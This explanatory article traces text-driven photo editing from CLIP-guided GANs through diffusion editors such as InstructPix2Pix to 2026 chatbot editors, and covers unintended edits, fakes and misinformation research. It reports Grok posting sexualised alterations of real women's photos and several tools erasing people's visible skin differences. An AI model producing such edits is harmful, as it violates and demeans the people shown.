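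These failure rates depend on whether the editors change only the intended attribute. When Ramesh and colleagues put back the pairs in which other attributes had also changed, all six systems failed more often for most combinations of attribute and group, with the greatest increase for facial hair and things that cover the face. Without the third check, they would have blamed face recognition for the effects of unintended edits.

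## What replaced CLIP-guided GANs?

Within about two years of StyleCLIP, researchers had moved text-based editing from GANs to diffusion models. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture remains. StyleCLIP needed a separate generator for each kind of picture, so the one for faces could not draw a street. A diffusion model trained on a huge collection of captioned pictures can draw almost any subject. It also takes text as input, so it doesn't need a CLIP score to guide it.

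Hertz, Mokady and colleagues write in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022) that the older editors succeed with carefully selected collections of images, such as human faces, but struggle with large and varied ones. The first diffusion-based editors did not completely remove that limit. Their main advantage was the ability to reproduce a real photograph much more exactly before changing it.

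### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Training starts with ordinary pictures and adds noise to them. If x₀ is a picture and n is random noise of the same size, the noisy picture at step t is

x_t = √α_t x₀ + √(1 − α_t) n

The number α_t falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last, which is commonly step 1,000. When α_t is 0.36, for example, the formula multiplies the picture by 0.6 and the noise by 0.8.

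A network, ε, receives the noisy picture and the step number and learns to predict the noise. Removing the predicted noise gives an estimate of the clean picture:

x̂₀ = (x_t − √(1 − α_t) ε(x_t, t)) / √α_t

At high noise levels this estimate is poor, because the network has little to go on. The program therefore moves only one step, mixing the estimate with the predicted noise in the proportions for step t − 1:

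x_{t−1} = √α_{t−1} x̂₀ + √(1 − α_{t−1}) ε(x_t, t)

It then runs the network again on the slightly cleaner picture, and continues until no noise is left.

This version of the procedure, called DDIM, adds no new randomness, so the same starting noise always produces the same picture. The steps can also run in reverse, from a photograph to noise that will reproduce it almost exactly. This is another form of inversion, and it can preserve much more detail than StyleGAN's. The noise for a picture of only 256×256 pixels has 196,608 numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, compared with 9,216 in a W+ code.

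### DiffusionCLIP: a better starting point

*DiffusionCLIP* (Kim, Kwon and Ye, 2021) combined this kind of inversion with CLIP. The paper shows that StyleCLIP's encoder, e4e, could fail when a photograph contained something unusual. In one example, a person rests a hand on a cheek, and e4e could not reproduce the hand because few of the generator's training images had one there. Reconstructed churches could look like different buildings.

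Diffusion did much better on faces. Its average pixel error was 0.020, compared with 0.061 for a step-by-step search for the code and 0.092 for e4e. On a measure of visible difference, the scores were 0.073, 0.126 and 0.221, in the same order.

A nearly perfect reconstruction is only the original photograph again, so the edit has to come from a change to the network. Kim and colleagues convert a photograph to noise with the original network and turn it back into a picture with a second copy, which they train. Training reduces

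1 − cos(ΔI, ΔT) + λ₁ |x₀ − x̂| + λ₂ L_face(x₀, x̂)

where x₀ is the photograph and x̂ is the edited picture. The first term comes from StyleGAN-NADA and compares the change in CLIP's picture embeddings, ΔI, with the change between two phrases, ΔT, such as "face" and "angry face". The second term compares pixels and the third uses face recognition. Both compare the result with the photograph itself, whereas StyleCLIP's identity loss compared it with the generator's reconstruction.

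The amount of noise controls how much can change. Kim and colleagues usually stopped adding noise between steps 300 and 600 out of 1,000. 300 steps were enough to change skin colour, but turning a person into a Pixar character required 500 or 700 because the shape of the face had to change too.

Training DiffusionCLIP for one phrase took 1 to 7 minutes on a workstation graphics card, and the trained network could then edit other pictures of the same kind. *Towards Real-time Text-driven Image Manipulation with Unconditional Diffusion Models* (2023) gives a time of a few seconds for each further picture. Training was much faster than for StyleCLIP's mappers, though on a different card. StyleCLIP's global directions were still faster to use. DiffusionCLIP also worked at a lower resolution, 256×256 pixels compared with 1024×1024 for StyleCLIP's faces.

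Kim and colleagues surveyed 50 people to compare their editor, DiffusionCLIP, with StyleCLIP's global directions. Half of the 40 portraits were ordinary and half were difficult, with unusual angles, hands or fine details. The table gives the percentage of votes for DiffusionCLIP.

| Portraits | Angry, makeup, beard, tanned | Zombie, sketch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 50.10 | 88.90 |
| Difficult | 69.65 | 94.60 |

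DiffusionCLIP and StyleCLIP tied on everyday changes to ordinary portraits, so DiffusionCLIP's more exact reconstruction mattered to voters mainly when the photograph was hard to reproduce. The comparison on zombies and sketches was unfair to StyleCLIP, because its generator could only draw realistic faces. StyleGAN-NADA is a fairer comparison there, since it retrains the generator, and DiffusionCLIP won 71 per cent of the votes against it for ordinary portraits and 80 per cent for difficult ones.

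DiffusionCLIP's advantage over StyleCLIP was larger in the face recognition test than in the votes. After edits for makeup, tanned skin and grey hair, the similarity to the original face was 0.70 for DiffusionCLIP and 0.35 for StyleCLIP.

Four of the five diffusion models in these experiments still covered one subject each: faces, dogs, bedrooms or churches. The fifth was trained on ImageNet, which contains images of many kinds of objects and animals, and was the first sign that one editor might handle photographs in general. But the models still had to be trained again for each new phrase.

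### Prompt-to-Prompt: keeping the layout

By 2022, text-to-image models such as Google's Imagen and OpenAI's DALL·E 2 could draw a picture from nearly any caption. But if a user changed one word of the caption and generated the picture again, the result was often completely different. Hertz and colleagues found that adding "white" to "dog" often changed the dog's shape as well as its colour, even when the model started from the same noise.

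One solution was to mark an area by hand and let the model redraw only that area. This protects the rest of the picture, but marking the area takes effort, and the model discards everything inside it, so this method can't change an object's texture while keeping its shape.

Hertz and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, found a way to preserve the layout without marking anything. One of them, Daniel Cohen-Or, had also worked on StyleCLIP. Their method, Prompt-to-Prompt, relies on cross-attention, the part of the network that connects words to places in the picture. At every denoising step, the network calculates

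M = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

Q holds a list of d numbers for each position in the picture, and K holds one for each word (or part of a word). The more closely a position's list matches a word's, the more weight M gives that word at that position. The network then multiplies M by V, a third set of lists that carries the content of each word, so M determines where each word affects the picture and V determines how.

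Prompt-to-Prompt generates two pictures from the same noise, one for the old caption and one for the new. At each step it copies the attention weights M from the first picture into the second but uses the values V from the new caption. Suppose one position in a picture of a "lemon cake" gives "lemon" a weight of 0.7 and "cake" a weight of 0.3. If the user changes the caption to "pumpkin cake", that position keeps both weights, but the 0.7 now applies to "pumpkin". In the example by Hertz and colleagues, the cake kept its shape and place, and some lemons in the background became pumpkins.

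Copying M at every step can preserve too much of the original image. When the caption changed from a bicycle to a car, the result still looked like a bicycle. Because the early steps settle the composition, the method can copy the weights only during those steps and generate the new object in the later ones. If the user adds words to a caption, the method copies the weights for the old words and the network calculates those for the new ones.

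The user can also multiply one word's weights by a number between −2 and 2. In "snowy mountain", the number applied to "snowy" controls the amount of snow. This multiplier has the same purpose as StyleCLIP's strength α, but it applies to a word in a caption and works for any subject the model can draw.

The method required no training, but Hertz and colleagues presented only preliminary results for real photographs. The user had to write a caption that suited the photograph, and the program had to find noise that reproduced the photograph. DiffusionCLIP had done this almost perfectly, but it was harder with the text-guided models. Reducing the caption's influence made the reconstruction more accurate but large edits harder, much like the tradeoff that Tov and colleagues had found in StyleGAN. Where the reconstruction was poor, Hertz and colleagues used the attention weights to locate the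 edited object and restored the original pixels everywhere else. However, the coarse attention grids limited how precisely they could mark an object, and the method could not move objects.

*A Survey of Multimodal-Guided Image Editing with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) describes a large family of later editors that also work by manipulating attention. Prompt-to-Prompt could also be used to produce large numbers of matching before-and-after pictures.

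### InstructPix2Pix: from captions to instructions

All the editors described so far work from captions, or phrases that serve as captions, which describe the desired picture. An instruction names the change instead. To take a hat off a puppy with a caption-based editor, a user might have to describe the whole scene without the hat, while an instruction-based editor needs only "Remove the hat." *Diffusion Model-Based Image Editing* (2024) calls instructions more natural for users and names InstructPix2Pix as the first system that learned to edit pictures by following them.

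CLIP is a poor guide for following editing instructions because it learned to match captions to pictures. A picture with a hat in it could easily score well for "remove the hat". An editing model has to learn from examples what "remove" does to a picture. Such examples, which ManiGAN's developers had lacked, were still hard to collect on a large scale, so Brooks, Holynski and Efros (2022) generated them in *InstructPix2Pix*.

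They first produced the text. They took 700 captions of pictures from the internet and wrote an instruction and a new caption for each. They then used these examples to train GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, to do the same for other captions. Given "photograph of a girl riding a horse", it could produce the instruction "have her ride a dragon" and the caption "photograph of a girl riding a dragon". This gave them 454,445 sets, each with two captions and an instruction.

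Brooks and colleagues then used Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, to turn each pair of captions into a pair of pictures, and Prompt-to-Prompt to keep the two pictures alike. The right amount of copying between the pictures depends on the edit, since adding a dragon requires a bigger change than altering a colour, and it can't be determined from the captions alone. They therefore generated 100 pairs of pictures for each pair of captions, with a different random amount of copying each time, which implies about 45 million pairs in total. For the training data, they kept the pairs in which the pictures had changed in the same direction as the captions, as measured by CLIP, but they did not use CLIP to score users' edits.

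The editor is a modified version of Stable Diffusion. To save computation, Stable Diffusion compresses a picture into a smaller grid of numbers, removes noise from that grid and expands the result. Brooks and colleagues added inputs for the original picture and used the instruction in place of a caption. They then trained the network to predict the noise in a noisy version of the correct result, given the original and the instruction. After training, an edit took seconds and required no inversion or further training for the photograph.

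Users can adjust how closely the result follows the photograph and how closely it follows the instruction. During training, Brooks and colleagues left out the picture in 5 per cent of examples, the instruction in another 5 per cent, and both in a further 5 per cent. The network therefore learned to predict noise with or without each of them. If e(I, T) is its prediction with picture I and instruction T, and ∅ marks a missing input, the prediction used at each step is

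ẽ = e(∅, ∅) + s_I [e(I, ∅) − e(∅, ∅)] + s_T [e(I, T) − e(I, ∅)]

The first bracket isolates the effect of seeing the picture, and the second isolates what the instruction adds. The weights s_I and s_T exaggerate these effects. Suppose that for one number in the grid the three predictions are 0.10 with neither input, 0.30 with the picture, and 0.34 with both. With both weights at 1, the formula gives 0.34, the ordinary prediction. With s_I at 1.5 and s_T at 7.5, it gives

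0.10 + 1.5 × 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.04 = 0.70

and the instruction, which had hardly affected the prediction before, now contributes as much as the picture. Brooks and colleagues usually got the best results with s_I between 1 and 1.5 and s_T between 5 and 10. They still adjusted the weights for each example, so sentences had not yet freed users from the kind of tuning that StyleCLIP needed.

InstructPix2Pix compares its editor with SDEdit, which adds some noise to a photograph and then removes it, guided by a new caption. For the same degree of change towards the caption, InstructPix2Pix kept the picture closer to the original. Both measurements used CLIP, and one of them had also been used to select InstructPix2Pix's training data, which may have helped it somewhat.

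In two further tests, the editor tended to make only subtle or stylistic changes when trained on fewer examples, and it preserved less of the original image when CLIP wasn't used to select the training data.

Brooks and colleagues also show failures. The editor could not change the viewpoint, had trouble with counting and with instructions such as "move it to the left of the image", and sometimes changed far too much or failed to isolate the right object. Its edits also linked profession with gender when it was told to make people look like flight attendants or doctors, as StyleCLIP's edits had with "soldier face" and "teacher face".

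A follow-up called FoI tried to limit the excessive changes. According to *Diffusion Model-Based Image Editing*, FoI uses the attention inside InstructPix2Pix to find the region an instruction refers to and concentrates the edit there.

### The editors of 2026

Like InstructPix2Pix, current editors take a photograph and a sentence and return the edited photograph. PetaPixel's *British People Fatten Themselves With AI to Get Weight Loss Drugs* (2026) mentions Google's Nano Banana and ChatGPT's image generator as tools that people without editing skills now use. Both run on their makers' servers, so outside researchers can study the pictures they return but not the models.

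Researchers know more about editors whose weights they can download. In *ConserveEdit*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) list Step1X-Edit, Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Edit and Black Forest Labs' FLUX.1 Kontext among the systems that have made instructions a general way to edit pictures. They trace these systems to latent diffusion, the compressed form of diffusion that Stable Diffusion uses, and to flow matching, a closely related method in which the network learns which way to move from noise towards a picture. Qwen-Image-Edit still has a guidance weight like those in InstructPix2Pix. Jiang and colleagues set it to 4 and used 20 denoising steps.

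The training data have improved along with the models. InstructPix2Pix learned from pairs in which both pictures were artificial. For the later collection MagicBrush, people wrote the instructions and marked the areas to change, and DALL·E 2 made the edits. Pico-Banana-400K contains real photographs from Open Images, a public collection, and edits of them made with Nano Banana. In *Seeing the Edit*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) count 257,726 single-instruction edits in Pico-Banana-400K after removing duplicates. The instructions cover 35 types of edit, including changes to people's expressions, the position of objects and the font of a text.

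In this kind of collection, a strong editing model produces the examples from which other models can learn. This is much cheaper than having people retouch hundreds of thousands of photographs. But if Nano Banana smooths a face while replacing a sign, the smoothing becomes part of the "correct" answer unless somebody filters it out.

Editors are hard to rank because a good edit has to change one thing and preserve the rest. Jiang and colleagues tested Qwen-Image-Edit on all 1,053 edits in MagicBrush's test set. Each edit comes with a correct result and a hand-drawn mask of the area that should change. The table shows two of their measurements. The first is how similar the output is to the correct result, measured with DINOv2, a network that compares the content of pictures, where 1 is identical. The second is how closely the area outside the mask matches the original, in decibels, where higher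 is better.

| Method | Similarity to correct result | Match outside the mask |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original photograph, unedited | 0.868 | identical |
| Qwen-Image-Edit, one edit | 0.666 | 12.1 dB |
| Qwen-Image-Edit, output fed back in | 0.485 | 9.9 dB |
| Qwen-Image-Edit, one edit pasted in through the mask | 0.853 | identical |

The unedited photograph has the best score in the table, because most of these edits affect only a small part of the scene and doing nothing gives a picture very close to the correct one. FLUX.1 Fill, a Black Forest Labs model that redraws only a marked area, scored 0.870, barely above the unedited photograph, and its edits followed the instructions less well than the other masked edits. A ranking based on similarity alone would therefore favour models that change little.

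Newer tests score how well an edit follows the instruction separately from how well it preserves the rest of the picture. *MTEdit* (2026) rates preservation from 0 to 10. A picture gets 10 if only the authorised changes are visible and 6 if there are noticeable unintended changes but the main scene is still recognisable. The preservation score gives no credit for following the instruction or for general quality, so a dramatic edit can't make up for a damaged background.

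### Changes that nobody asked for

The 12.1 decibels in the table correspond to a typical difference of about a quarter of the range from black to white, in areas that should not have changed. An instruction-based editor alters these areas because it generates a complete new picture, so the sign, the face next to it and the wall behind them all go through the network.

That figure overstates how bad the pictures look. If the editor zooms in slightly, every edge moves and the pixels no longer match, although a viewer might hardly notice. The test also used 512×512-pixel pictures, and Qwen-Image-Edit works best at 1024×1024. On 160 edits repeated at the larger size, the match improved from 12.2 to 22.3 decibels. The unrequested changes that remained were much smaller, with a typical difference of about 8 per cent of the range.

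They also accumulate over successive edits, because each new edit starts from the altered picture. *On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multi-Turn Image Editing* (2026) gives examples of ten edits in a row by an editor trained without a component meant to protect identity. In one, a chef's appearance began to drift at the first edit, and by the tenth the chef looked like someone else. In another, an aircraft gradually changed its position and angle. When the editor was trained with that component, the chef and the aircraft stayed much closer to the original over all ten edits.

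One remedy is to paste only the requested area back into the original photograph, as in the last row of the table, which leaves every pixel outside the mask unchanged. But a tight mask would also cut off changes around the object that belong to the edit, such as the ripples InstructPix2Pix added around new boats on a lake, or the reflection of a new skyline in the water.

Most users won't draw a mask either, so software has to find the right area from the instruction. When Jiang and colleagues used automatic masks, 48 per cent of single pasted edits changed a face or a piece of text that should have stayed the same. Their system, ConserveEdit, checks each proposed edit separately for progress, damage and image quality, and discards it if it fails any check. This reduced these unwanted changes to 2 per cent, but only 53 per cent of requests ended in an edit that met all the conditions.

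*When the Edit Changes the Patient* (2026) tested Prompt-to-Prompt, InstructPix2Pix and SDEdit on photographs of the retina, where the edited picture should still show the same eye. With all three, stronger edits preserved less of the eye's identity, and even minor edits could cause a drastic loss. When the researchers chose SDEdit's settings to make the edit succeed, people who compared the pictures thought they showed different eyes more often than the same eye. For the other two methods, people judged this about as well as they did for pairs of real photographs.

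In ordinary use, too, AI edits can change parts of a photograph that the user didn't ask to change. In *I Asked AI to Add a Dog to My Photo*, Smith (2026) describes asking for a dog and getting back a picture in which the writer's own face had also changed. Full Fact's *Row over 'Jimmy Savile' banner images in Makerfield by-election* reports on a campaign photograph in which someone had used AI to replace a banner, according to the forensics expert Siwei Lyu. The arrow logo on a neighbouring sign had become blurred, and the lettering on a window in the background was garbled.

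Jiang and colleagues cite an observation from work on Agent Banana, another editing system, that areas which should stay the same drift towards what the generator usually draws. This is a concern for faces because, if the training pictures contain few people with scars or skin conditions, a redrawn face may lose those features even when the instruction is about something else.

This may have happened to Rhiannon Morgan, a Welsh woman with a rare condition that affects her skin. In a photograph in a workplace newsletter, her skin was smooth, and the redness and hard skin on her hands were gone. According to Tech Times UK's *'I Don't Know Who That Person Is'* (2026), her colleagues had reportedly used AI only to rearrange pictures. The design company Canva said it does not automatically retouch photographs and was investigating, so the cause is unconfirmed.

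In October 2026, BBC Wales tested five AI tools on photographs of people with visible differences, a term that includes scars, birthmarks and skin conditions. It asked the tools to "make this person normal". In the first test, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok removed the visible differences and left the person's hair and clothing unchanged, while Claude and Meta AI refused.

Unlike in the case of the dog, the instruction here called for a change to the person, but it did not specify what to change. Three of the tools altered the visible difference as though it were what was not normal. Jaymie Thomas, co-founder of the organisation AI Wales, attributed this to training material, since AI tools are more likely to reproduce what appears in it often. The edits were precise enough to alter a face while preserving hair and clothing, so better preservation of the surroundings would not have prevented the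 result.

The refusals were inconsistent. Tech Times UK reports that Gemini declined to edit a second photograph, while ChatGPT and Grok made the requested change again.

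## How much easier did text make it to fake a photograph?

Anyone with a chatbot can now upload a photograph, type "give him grey hair" and get back an edited copy. Typing is only part of what makes this easy. The model behind the chatbot is also far better than StyleCLIP, runs on its owner's computers, and is available in an app that many people already use. Earlier editors had accepted text, but StyleCLIP made typing work for a much wider range of changes in 2021. Most of the other advantages came later.

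### One edit in three different years

Suppose someone in late 2020 wanted to give grey hair to a brown-haired man in a photograph of a street. They could have used the single-channel method of Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman. They would have cropped the man's face, found its latent code, collected 10 to 30 portraits of grey-haired people and tried the channels that a program ranked highest.

With StyleCLIP's global directions, the user still had to crop the face and find its code, but could type "hair" and "grey hair" instead of collecting portraits and searching through channels. Patashnik and colleagues got almost the same picture from both methods.

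Both methods also returned only the cropped portrait, so a faker had to paste the new face back into the original photograph with other software. Current editors work on the whole scene. *Who Shaped What?* (2026) describes a tool that sends Google's Nano Banana the full picture, with a description of the change and an instruction to preserve everything else.

| What the edit took | Single channels, 2020 | StyleCLIP, 2021 | Chatbot editor, 2026 |
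| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge | Running research code and judging channels by eye | Running a prepared program and choosing two phrases | Writing a request |
| Data | 10 to 30 example portraits | None | None |
| Hardware | A graphics card | A graphics card, or a free one online | A phone or any computer |
| Time | A search by hand for each new attribute | Seconds, after four hours of preparation for each generator | A sentence and a short wait, repeated if the result is wrong |
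| Money | Nothing beyond the hardware | Nothing, with the free card | Nothing within the free limits, or a subscription |
| Controls | Strength | Strength, threshold and both phrases | The wording, and in some tools a marked area |
| Pictures | Subjects with their own generator, such as faces | The same, including animals, cars and churches | Almost any photograph |

For most people, adding grey hair to a photograph in 2020 was easier than it looks in the table. Only the first person who wanted a given edit had to search for a channel, and after that anyone could reuse the slider. FaceApp and Photoshop already offered ready-made ageing. StyleCLIP saved the most work on edits that nobody had prepared, such as a particular hairstyle or a celebrity's likeness.

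People without editing skills could already get a photograph changed by describing what they wanted to another person. *REALEDIT* (2025) collected more than 57,000 examples from two Reddit forums where members post photographs with requests and others carry them out. The forums have over 1.5 million members between them. Seemingly simple requests from these forums were still difficult for AI models in early 2025. But a model produces an edit immediately and in private, whereas someone who wanted a malicious fake from a forum had to show the request to strangers, who could refuse.

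### What StyleCLIP changed and what came later

StyleCLIP changed how users asked for an edit. It generated pictures with StyleGAN2, which Nvidia had published in 2019. Max Woolf, the early user who edited Mark Zuckerberg's portrait, explains on the blog minimaxir that StyleCLIP's developers had prepared notebooks for Colab, a free Google service that runs code on Google's graphics cards. Woolf simplified the notebooks further, so by April 2021 a patient person could edit a face without writing code or buying hardware.

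The photograph still had to be a human-like portrait, because Woolf found that anything else came out as "garbage". StyleGAN2's licence also prohibited commercial use, and Woolf warned readers not to sell StyleCLIP. This restriction probably helped keep StyleCLIP out of the apps most people use.

The models improved most after typed instructions were already in use. InstructPix2Pix (2022) and Alibaba's newer Qwen-Image-Edit both take a picture and a sentence, so the text interface can't explain any difference between them. In the tests of *WiseEdit* (2025), InstructPix2Pix scored 34.4 overall and Qwen-Image-Edit 60.2. InstructPix2Pix was at a disadvantage on the tasks that supply several pictures, but it scored only 42.8 even on tasks with a single picture.

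*An Empirical Study of GPT-4o Image Generation Capabilities* (2025) found that OpenAI's GPT-4o failed less often than the other editors tested, across many kinds of edit. According to *EditReward* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), models that companies keep on their own servers performed better than those anyone can download, partly because the companies had better private training data. A faker who wants the best editor therefore has to send the request to a company, which can refuse it.

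Free access to image generators spread later still. In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) counted the Community Notes on AI-generated images month by month. These notes are corrections that users of the social network X attach to misleading posts. The number rose at about the time OpenAI gave free users GPT-4o's image generation in April 2025, and again with Google's Nano Banana Pro.

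Typed instructions were more than two years old by then, so they alone can't explain these jumps. Free access may explain them, and so may better pictures. The monthly counts can't separate the two because new models and wider access often arrived together.

Fact-checkers have found direct traces of such mainstream products. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026) analysed 112 pictures, videos and other items from the charity Full Fact's published checks in which AI was or might have been involved. Thirty-six carried a watermark or a label. Eighteen of those marks came from Google's Gemini, four from Grok, the chatbot built into X, and three from OpenAI's video generator Sora. Gemini may be over-represented, because 13 of its marks were invisible ones that Google's own detector can read, and other companies' pictures may carry nothing comparable.

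Grok users can alter a picture on the same social network where other people will see it, without saving the file or opening another program. StyleCLIP did not contribute to this change, which affects how pictures spread as much as how people make them.

### Has anyone measured the difference?

No published study seems to have compared how quickly or successfully beginners can alter the same photograph with a text-driven editor and with manual tools. The closest experiments each differ in an important way.

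In *Diffusion Brush*, Gholami and Xiao (2023) gave five people three minutes per picture to repair flaws. In that time, they completed an average of 1.2 edits with Photoshop's content-aware fill and manual editing, 5.1 with the researchers' own Diffusion Brush, and 5.9 with ordinary diffusion inpainting, which redraws a marked area.

That is a four- to fivefold saving, but all five participants were experienced with editing software, and three used Photoshop every day. They worked on AI-generated pictures and marked the areas to change by hand. Gholami and Xiao also counted edits regardless of quality.

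Mehta, Jagatap and colleagues (2023), in *Can deepfakes be created by novice users?*, studied people who had never specialised in deepfakes, but asked them to make a video rather than a photograph. The participants, recruited through a university, had two hours to make a colleague of the researchers appear to speak a sentence he had not said. Nine of 39 produced a complete fake with picture and sound when they had to find their own software, and 17 of 29 did so when the researchers supplied tools and tutorials.

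The success rate rose from 23 to 59 per cent, but the second group was drawn from the first and had already practised. Those who came back may also have been keener. Even so, the result fits the pilot tests, where the hardest part was finding the right tool, followed by getting it to run. A chatbot removes both problems. However, none of the finished videos convinced the human examiners.

Drawing on a picture is sometimes a faster way to give an instruction than text alone. In *Enhancing Generative AI Image Refinement with Scribbles and Annotations* (2026), people took 30.3 seconds on average to change an object's orientation with words alone, and 16.9 seconds when they could draw on the picture. They preferred words for changes to the whole picture, such as its lighting, and one participant saw no reason to paint a sky when asking for one was enough.

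Experienced editors also complain that written instructions give them too little control. *From Semantic Editing Intentions to Persistent Parametric Controls for AI-Assisted Image Editing* (Amin, Dutoit and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with eight people who edit pictures regularly. One called AI "a hit or miss", and an architect used it for quick work but edited final presentations by hand.

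Amin and colleagues then built an editor that turns a request such as "more dramatic" into a set of sliders with suggested starting values. Twelve experienced users strongly preferred these sliders to ones they had to set up themselves, but felt less in control with them. Typing may therefore save little work for a professional who wants an exact result. These drawbacks matter less to someone faking a photograph, who often needs only a picture that looks real at a glance.

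### Woolf's comparison with Photoshop

In 2021, Woolf considered whether editing faces this way was ethical and concluded that StyleCLIP was "no different than what Adobe Photoshop has done for decades". He also argued that a tool confined to human portraits could not mislead people in other contexts, and that turning Zuckerberg into Elon Musk would not cause a worldwide panic. He added that FaceApp had offered similar edits for years and was still at the top of the App Store charts, without serious harm to democracy.

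The comparison with Photoshop still holds for what is possible, since a skilled retoucher with enough time can fake almost any photograph, but it leaves out how many people have the skill and the time. This mattered little in 2021, because a StyleCLIP user had to adjust the strength and threshold for each edit, and Woolf himself thought there were more practical ways to edit a portrait. It matters more now that an untrained person can ask for a change to a whole scene in one sentence.

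Woolf's second argument no longer applies to current editors, which can place a person in a street, a courtroom or a crowd. Even in 2021, the argument applied more to his notebook than to the method, which could also edit cars and churches. A portrait can also misrepresent a person without showing a scene around them. Woolf found that StyleCLIP could easily change someone's apparent race, sex or age, and he deliberately left those edits out of his post.

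He advised using StyleCLIP only on public figures. That protects private people from embarrassment, but public figures are the people political fakers most want to imitate. In Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues' collection, 58 of the 112 items misrepresented what prominent politicians had done or thought.

### Are fears about AI fakes overblown?

In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue more broadly against alarm. They accept that AI makes false material easier to produce, but say the difficulty of producing it never limited its effect. The internet already holds far more misinformation than people look at. A small group of very active users consumes most of it, and they seek it out because they distrust institutions or strongly support one political side. Producing more misinformation will not create more such people, and everyone's attention is limited.

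Simon and colleagues also doubt that better-looking fakes would change much. Photoshop had long allowed people to make false pictures look real, but many didn't bother, perhaps because a rough picture can seem more authentic. AI can help reliable news organisations too. Since most people see much more reliable news than misinformation, Simon and colleagues estimate that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news to shift the balance towards misinformation. For fakes tailored to individuals, they think the cost of reaching people matters more than the cost of making them.

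Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence behind this argument comes mostly from rich democracies, and they don't rule out worse effects elsewhere. Simon and Altay later applied the same reasoning to voting in *Generative AI and elections*, and again called the concerns overblown.

*Synthetic Politics* (2025) examined posts on X about the 2024 US presidential election and classified 12.33 per cent of the images as AI-generated. Ten per cent of the people who shared images accounted for 80 per cent of the AI-generated ones. This supports what Simon and colleagues say about concentration, although the count includes harmless AI images.

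Nobody seems to have published a point-by-point reply, but later findings challenge the idea that fakes made with AI only add to the misinformation that goes unseen. Among posts whose images had drawn a note, Chrysidis and colleagues looked at the 1 per cent with the most likes, reposts and replies each month. AI-generated images were 1.56 times as common there as in the whole sample, while real photographs with false captions were slightly less common. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (2025) also found that AI-generated misinformation drew more engagement than other misleading posts, even after adjustment for whether volunteers had flagged manipulated pictures or video.

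Higher engagement doesn't mean people believed the pictures. Much of it came from likes, and posts with miscaptioned photographs drew relatively more replies and reposts. The first correction took longer for AI images, a median of 11.7 hours compared with 9.4 for miscaptioned photographs, which may have given the AI images more time to spread. Both studies cover only posts that somebody noticed, so they provide little evidence about the fakes that nobody saw, which are central to Simon and colleagues' argument.

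Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues describe a position between alarm and dismissal, in which some false claims affect some audiences in particular circumstances. They judged that 46 of their 112 items had substantive potential to contribute to harm, such as unrest, fraud or damage to health. The other 66 had little or none, most often because too few people believed them or the subject was trivial. These are structured judgements about possible effects, not measurements of actual ones, but they suggest that neither alarm nor dismissal fits the whole collection.

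The argument about attention applies only to fakes that need an audience. People in Britain who altered photographs of their own bodies to get weight-loss drugs had to deceive only whoever approved the prescription. A sexual fake can hurt the person it shows even if only a few classmates see it. Simon and colleagues recognise this, and warn that excessive worry about misinformation could overshadow sexual fakes, identity theft and scams. For these uses, how easy it is to make a convincing picture matters a great deal.

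### How many debunked fakes involve AI?

Several organisations have counted how often fact-checkers deal with AI. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) adds up the work of fact-checkers in the EU and Norway in monthly reports, including *FIFA World Cup 2026* (2026). NewsMeter's *OSINT Pulse* (2025) gives EDMO's figures for October 2025, and EDMO (2026) reported a record for December 2025. ImageWhisperer's *Monthly Fact Check Intelligence Report* (2026) covers a worldwide sample, which Google's Gemini sorted into categories.

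| Source | What it counted | Share involving AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues | Full Fact's checks, January 2025 to March 2026 | 24% |
| NewsMeter | European fact-checks, October 2025 | 210 of 1,722 (12%) |
| EDMO | European fact-checks, December 2025 | 252 of 1,605 (16%) |
| EDMO | European fact-checks, June 2026 | 210 of 1,361 (15%) |
| ImageWhisperer | Fact-checked claims worldwide, April 2026 | 291 of 867 (34%) |
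| Chrysidis and colleagues | Misleading images with notes on X, to January 2026 | 16.3% |

Full Fact's share would have been 8 per cent a year earlier, so it tripled to 24 per cent. But the 24 per cent includes suspected cases, and Full Fact was certain that only 33 of the 112 items involved AI. The European share has fluctuated since the end of 2025. It fell to about 11 per cent in May 2026 and recovered in June, probably because of a trend for AI-generated videos of football fans at the World Cup.

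The Brazilian fact-checking agency Lupa surveyed 1,294 fact-checks in at least ten languages. According to Agência Brasil (2026), 81.2 per cent of the AI cases dated from January 2024 or later. All these figures depend on what fact-checkers choose to investigate, and a rising share can mean that AI fakes have replaced other fakes without adding to the total.

None of the counts covers only photographs that somebody altered by typing. The fact-checkers' totals include video and sound, and many of the pictures did not start as photographs. Chrysidis and colleagues come closest, because they separate "AI-generated" images from "edited" ones, which made up another 23.3 per cent, but a real photograph altered with a chatbot could fall into either group. Notes about AI-generated images increased while notes about edited images stayed fairly stable, so the clearest growth is in wholly or largely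 synthetic pictures.

The largest group, at 60.2 per cent, was genuine pictures with misleading captions. Adding a false caption was already free and took no skill, so editing software can't make it much easier. A false caption works when almost any picture of a flood or a crowd will do. It's much less useful to someone who needs a picture of a particular person looking injured, undressed or in the wrong company, and cheap photo editing makes the most difference in those cases.

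## What harm have text-driven photo edits done?

The best-documented harm from text-driven photo editing is sexual. From late December 2025, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs of other people, mostly women, to show them undressed or in revealing clothes. Within two weeks Grok had posted millions of sexualised images. Altered photographs of celebrities and politicians have also spread widely, but the software that produced them is often unknown.

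No published account seems to connect StyleCLIP with a documented abuse. The research on sexual deepfakes reviewed in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) deals with specialised websites, phone apps, forums and general-purpose image generators. StyleCLIP would have been a poor tool for undressing people, because its face generator could draw a portrait but not a body. Someone may still have used it to misrepresent a person's face without anybody tracing the picture to StyleCLIP.

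### How Grok came to undress people on X

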